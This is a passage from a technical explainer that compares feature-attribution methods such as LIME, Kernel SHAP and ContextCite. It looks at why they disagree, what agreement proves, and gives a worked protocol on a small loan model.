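where the added ones keep the weights of the full and empty images finite. The size shares are almost even except at the extremes, so the gaps between patches are close to Shapley gaps, but nothing forces the attributions to add up.

The study compares quality scores rather than the attributions themselves. At $\sigma = 4$, SHAP's surrogate predicted the outputs for images near the original less accurately than LIME's. Least squares should produce this result, because LIME fits its surrogate to nearby images and SHAP, which uses the Shapley kernel, doesn't. Another objection in the study is that an almost entirely grey image carries little information. This is a fair criticism of the replacement rule, and it affects SHAP more than LIME because only the Shapley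 kernel gives such images much weight.

### Which parts of a prompt drove the answer?

When a language model answers a question from a document, the features can be the document's sentences. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes sentences at random, keeping each with probability 1/2. For each resulting subset, it records the log-odds of the model producing its original answer, then it fits a linear surrogate to these values with the lasso. Usually only a few sentences matter to an answer, so the lasso can find them from a few dozen random subsets, even when the document has more sentences than that.

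Without the lasso penalty, this is the equal-weight fit of Hammer and Holzman, and its coefficients converge to Banzhaf values on the log-odds scale as the number of samples grows. If the log-odds rise only when four sentences are all present, each sentence is credited with an eighth of the rise, and the penalty may then remove all four from the explanation.

MExGen, a 2024 method by Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, converts each generated text into a number, such as its similarity to the original answer. It then attributes that number to large units such as sentences and divides the important ones into smaller units. One variant, L-SHAP, approximates Shapley values within a neighbourhood of each unit. Another, C-LIME, limits how many units it removes at once, which brings its attributions closer to leave-one-out scores. For example, if an effect occurs only when three particular sentences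 out of 20 are all present, and C-LIME removes at most three sentences at once, it assigns each of those three between 78% and 100% of the effect. The Shapley value of each is 33%.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives a more controlled comparison on typed decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers without generating text. LIME and Kernel SHAP both deleted words and explained the same probability, and Kernel SHAP used 512 masks. The methods therefore differed only in their weights, LIME's ridge penalty and sampling noise. Kernel SHAP is exact here for texts of up to nine words, because they have at most 512 possible masks.

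On 100 inputs, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability slightly more than removing those that Kernel SHAP ranked highest. Delaunay found no significant difference on two related scores. Methods with similar scores can still give different explanations. The table shows the top five words for a 44-word medical note about a stroke. A model gave the note a 0.987 probability of needing immediate care.

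| Position | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | droop 0.061 | slurred 0.154 | droop 1.091 |
| 2 | slurred 0.052 | ambulance 0.146 | slurred 1.071 |
| 3 | sudden 0.032 | sudden 0.128 | sudden 1.013 |
| 4 | speech 0.031 | emergency 0.124 | ambulance 0.888 |
| 5 | ambulance 0.030 | droop 0.105 | emergency 0.834 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP share four of the five words, but only "sudden" has the same position, which gives a feature agreement of 0.8 and a rank agreement of 0.2 by Krishna and colleagues' measures. The last two columns use the same masks and weights, and differ only in whether Kernel SHAP explains the probability or its log-odds. They contain the same five words, but their rank agreement is also 0.2, so changing the output scale reordered this list as much as changing from LIME to Kernel SHAP did.

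For the words they share, Kernel SHAP's values are 1.7 to 4.9 times as large as LIME's. Redundancy among the words would explain this. Deleting any one word lowers the probability by less than 0.01, because the others are enough to signal an emergency. LIME's kernel gives more weight to notes with few deletions, where a redundant word rarely matters, and the ridge penalty shrinks LIME's coefficients further. The example doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the kernel and how much from the penalty.

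The order of the values in the Kernel SHAP column is uncertain because neighbouring values differ by less than 0.02. If the typical residual were 0.2, each value estimated from 512 masks would have a standard deviation of about 0.026, ignoring any gain from pairing. Delaunay also compared log-odds rankings from 512 masks with rankings from 1,024 and found a correlation of 0.86, so even a method that converges to the same values would probably not agree much better than that.

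Noise and weights both matter a great deal because the linear fit is poor. On yes-or-no questions about pairs of sentences, the surrogate with Shapley weights had a median weighted $R^2$ of 0.028 on the probability scale and 0.333 on log-odds, though the two figures describe different targets. Delaunay found no consistent benefit from log-odds on natural text. In tests with planted rules, surrogates fitted to log-odds recovered "any one suffices" rules more reliably and "all needed" rules less reliably.

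### What agreement proves

Agreement between two methods can be misleading, because both may make the same mistake. If both fill a patch of blue sky with its mean colour, for instance, both will overlook the patch. A biased model can also fool both by behaving harmlessly on artificial inputs. Patel notes that Slack and colleagues demonstrated this attack in 2020.

Disagreement is weak evidence too. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared LIME with attention weights, two SHAP variants for neural networks and two gradient-based methods on language tasks, and in most cases found no agreement between any of them. Earlier researchers had judged attention weights by their rank correlation with such methods. The paper argues that this is a poor test of quality, which seems right because a low correlation doesn't show which explanation is at fault.

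Practitioners still have to choose when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the options. Among their reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer, that its explanation matched their intuition, and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the participants who had encountered conflicting explanations at work, only a few proposed measuring how faithful each one was to the model.

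Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms a person prefers. This applies to the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values. But an accidental kernel width, a ridge penalty that dominates the fit, and a ranking that changes in the next run are errors whichever axioms a person prefers, and a user should rule them out before treating a disagreement as a matter of principle.

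### Do the attributions recover real effects in the data?

Agreement also can't establish that either method has found out something about the world. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, mostly in business research, and judged that 42.5% treated the attributions as evidence about the data rather than the model. To test this practice, they simulated 81 data sets from known formulas, trained the best model they could find on each, and measured two things:

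- Direction: when a feature changes slightly, does the explanation imply the right direction of change in the true outcome?
- Strength: does the ranking of features by overall importance match the true ranking?

Both methods did well on average, but in the worst cases LIME's score for direction and SHAP's score for strength fell to about 0.5. Guessing would also score 0.5 on direction, while the strength score is a rank correlation.

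The strength scores don't measure whether SHAP and LIME agree, because Wang and colleagues obtained each method's true ranking by running that same method on the known formula. If the known formula were the spam filter and a model had learned it perfectly, Shapley values and image LIME with a wide kernel would both score 1, even though Shapley values rank the phrase words highest and LIME ranks word 1 highest.

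Higher accuracy improved the results but didn't guarantee good ones, because equally accurate models can use different features. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, all within three percentage points of accuracy. In one data set with 20 features, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh for another. Correlated features were the main problem, since a model can use either feature of a correlated pair and predict equally well.

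Where SHAP ranked features similarly across the equally accurate models, its rankings also tended to match the true ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across data sets. For LIME the correlation was 0.70. How often the models made the same predictions was almost uncorrelated with how well the rankings matched the true ones (0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME). To learn about the data, it is therefore better to run one method on several good models than to run both LIME and SHAP on one. Even then, Wang and colleagues recommend using the result only to suggest hypotheses.

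### A protocol for small models

With a small model, it is possible to measure each cause of disagreement separately. Suppose a loan model adds 60 points if an applicant has collateral, or has both a high income and a clean repayment history. It adds another 12 points for a long-held bank account. The applicant we want to explain has all four, and the reference applicant who supplies the replacement values has none:

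$$v = 60(z_1 + z_2z_3 - z_1z_2z_3) + 12z_4.$$

Enumerating the masks means fixing the replacement rule and the output scale, querying the model on all 16 masks and storing the outputs. Every fit below uses these outputs, so the value function can't cause any differences between the fits.

The fit for each weighting keeps all four features, includes an intercept and uses no penalty. In the LIME rows, each mask has its effective weight under the default settings.

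| Weights | Collateral | Income and history, each | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley kernel, exact total | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| Equal (Banzhaf) | 45 | 15 | 12 |
| Image LIME | 33.4 | 14.3 | 11.3 |
| Text LIME | 37.2 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Tabular LIME | 54.8 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Leave-one-out again assigns zero to features that can replace each other. Text LIME assigns the account 20.3 points, although the account adds exactly 12 points to every application.

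**Studies should compare values and ranks separately.** The Shapley and Banzhaf rows have the same top feature, and their values correlate at 0.99. Their rank correlation is only 0.33, because the account comes second in one row and last in the other. A study could truthfully report any of these three results, so it should report several, and the largest difference in points.

With only 16 equally weighted masks, LIME's default ridge penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fifth, so the Banzhaf row becomes 36, 12, 12 and 9.6. Anyone who enumerates all the masks of a small model therefore has to switch the penalty off to get the exact values.

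To account for sampling, one can draw masks as each method would, repeat the run at least 20 times, and measure how consistent each method's results are before comparing it with another. With equal weights, income's limit is 3 points above the account's. A run of 100 masks puts them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and a run of 1,000 about 1% of the time. For paired Kernel SHAP, the gap is 2 points in the other direction, and the order is wrong about 26% of the time with 100 calls and 2% with 1,000. Under the text settings, the gap is only 0.04 points, so the order remains close to random at any practical sample size.

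The last change is to the replacement rule, keeping the Shapley kernel but using a different reference applicant. If the new reference applicant also has a long-held account, the account's Shapley value falls from 12 to 0, and the other three Shapley values don't change. This affects the account's value more than any change of weights in the table.

The same steps work for real models with about a dozen features. Exact Shapley values for Patel's census forest would require 163,840 forest evaluations per person ($4{,}096 \times 40$), less than three times the 60,000 that Kernel SHAP used with 1,500 masks.
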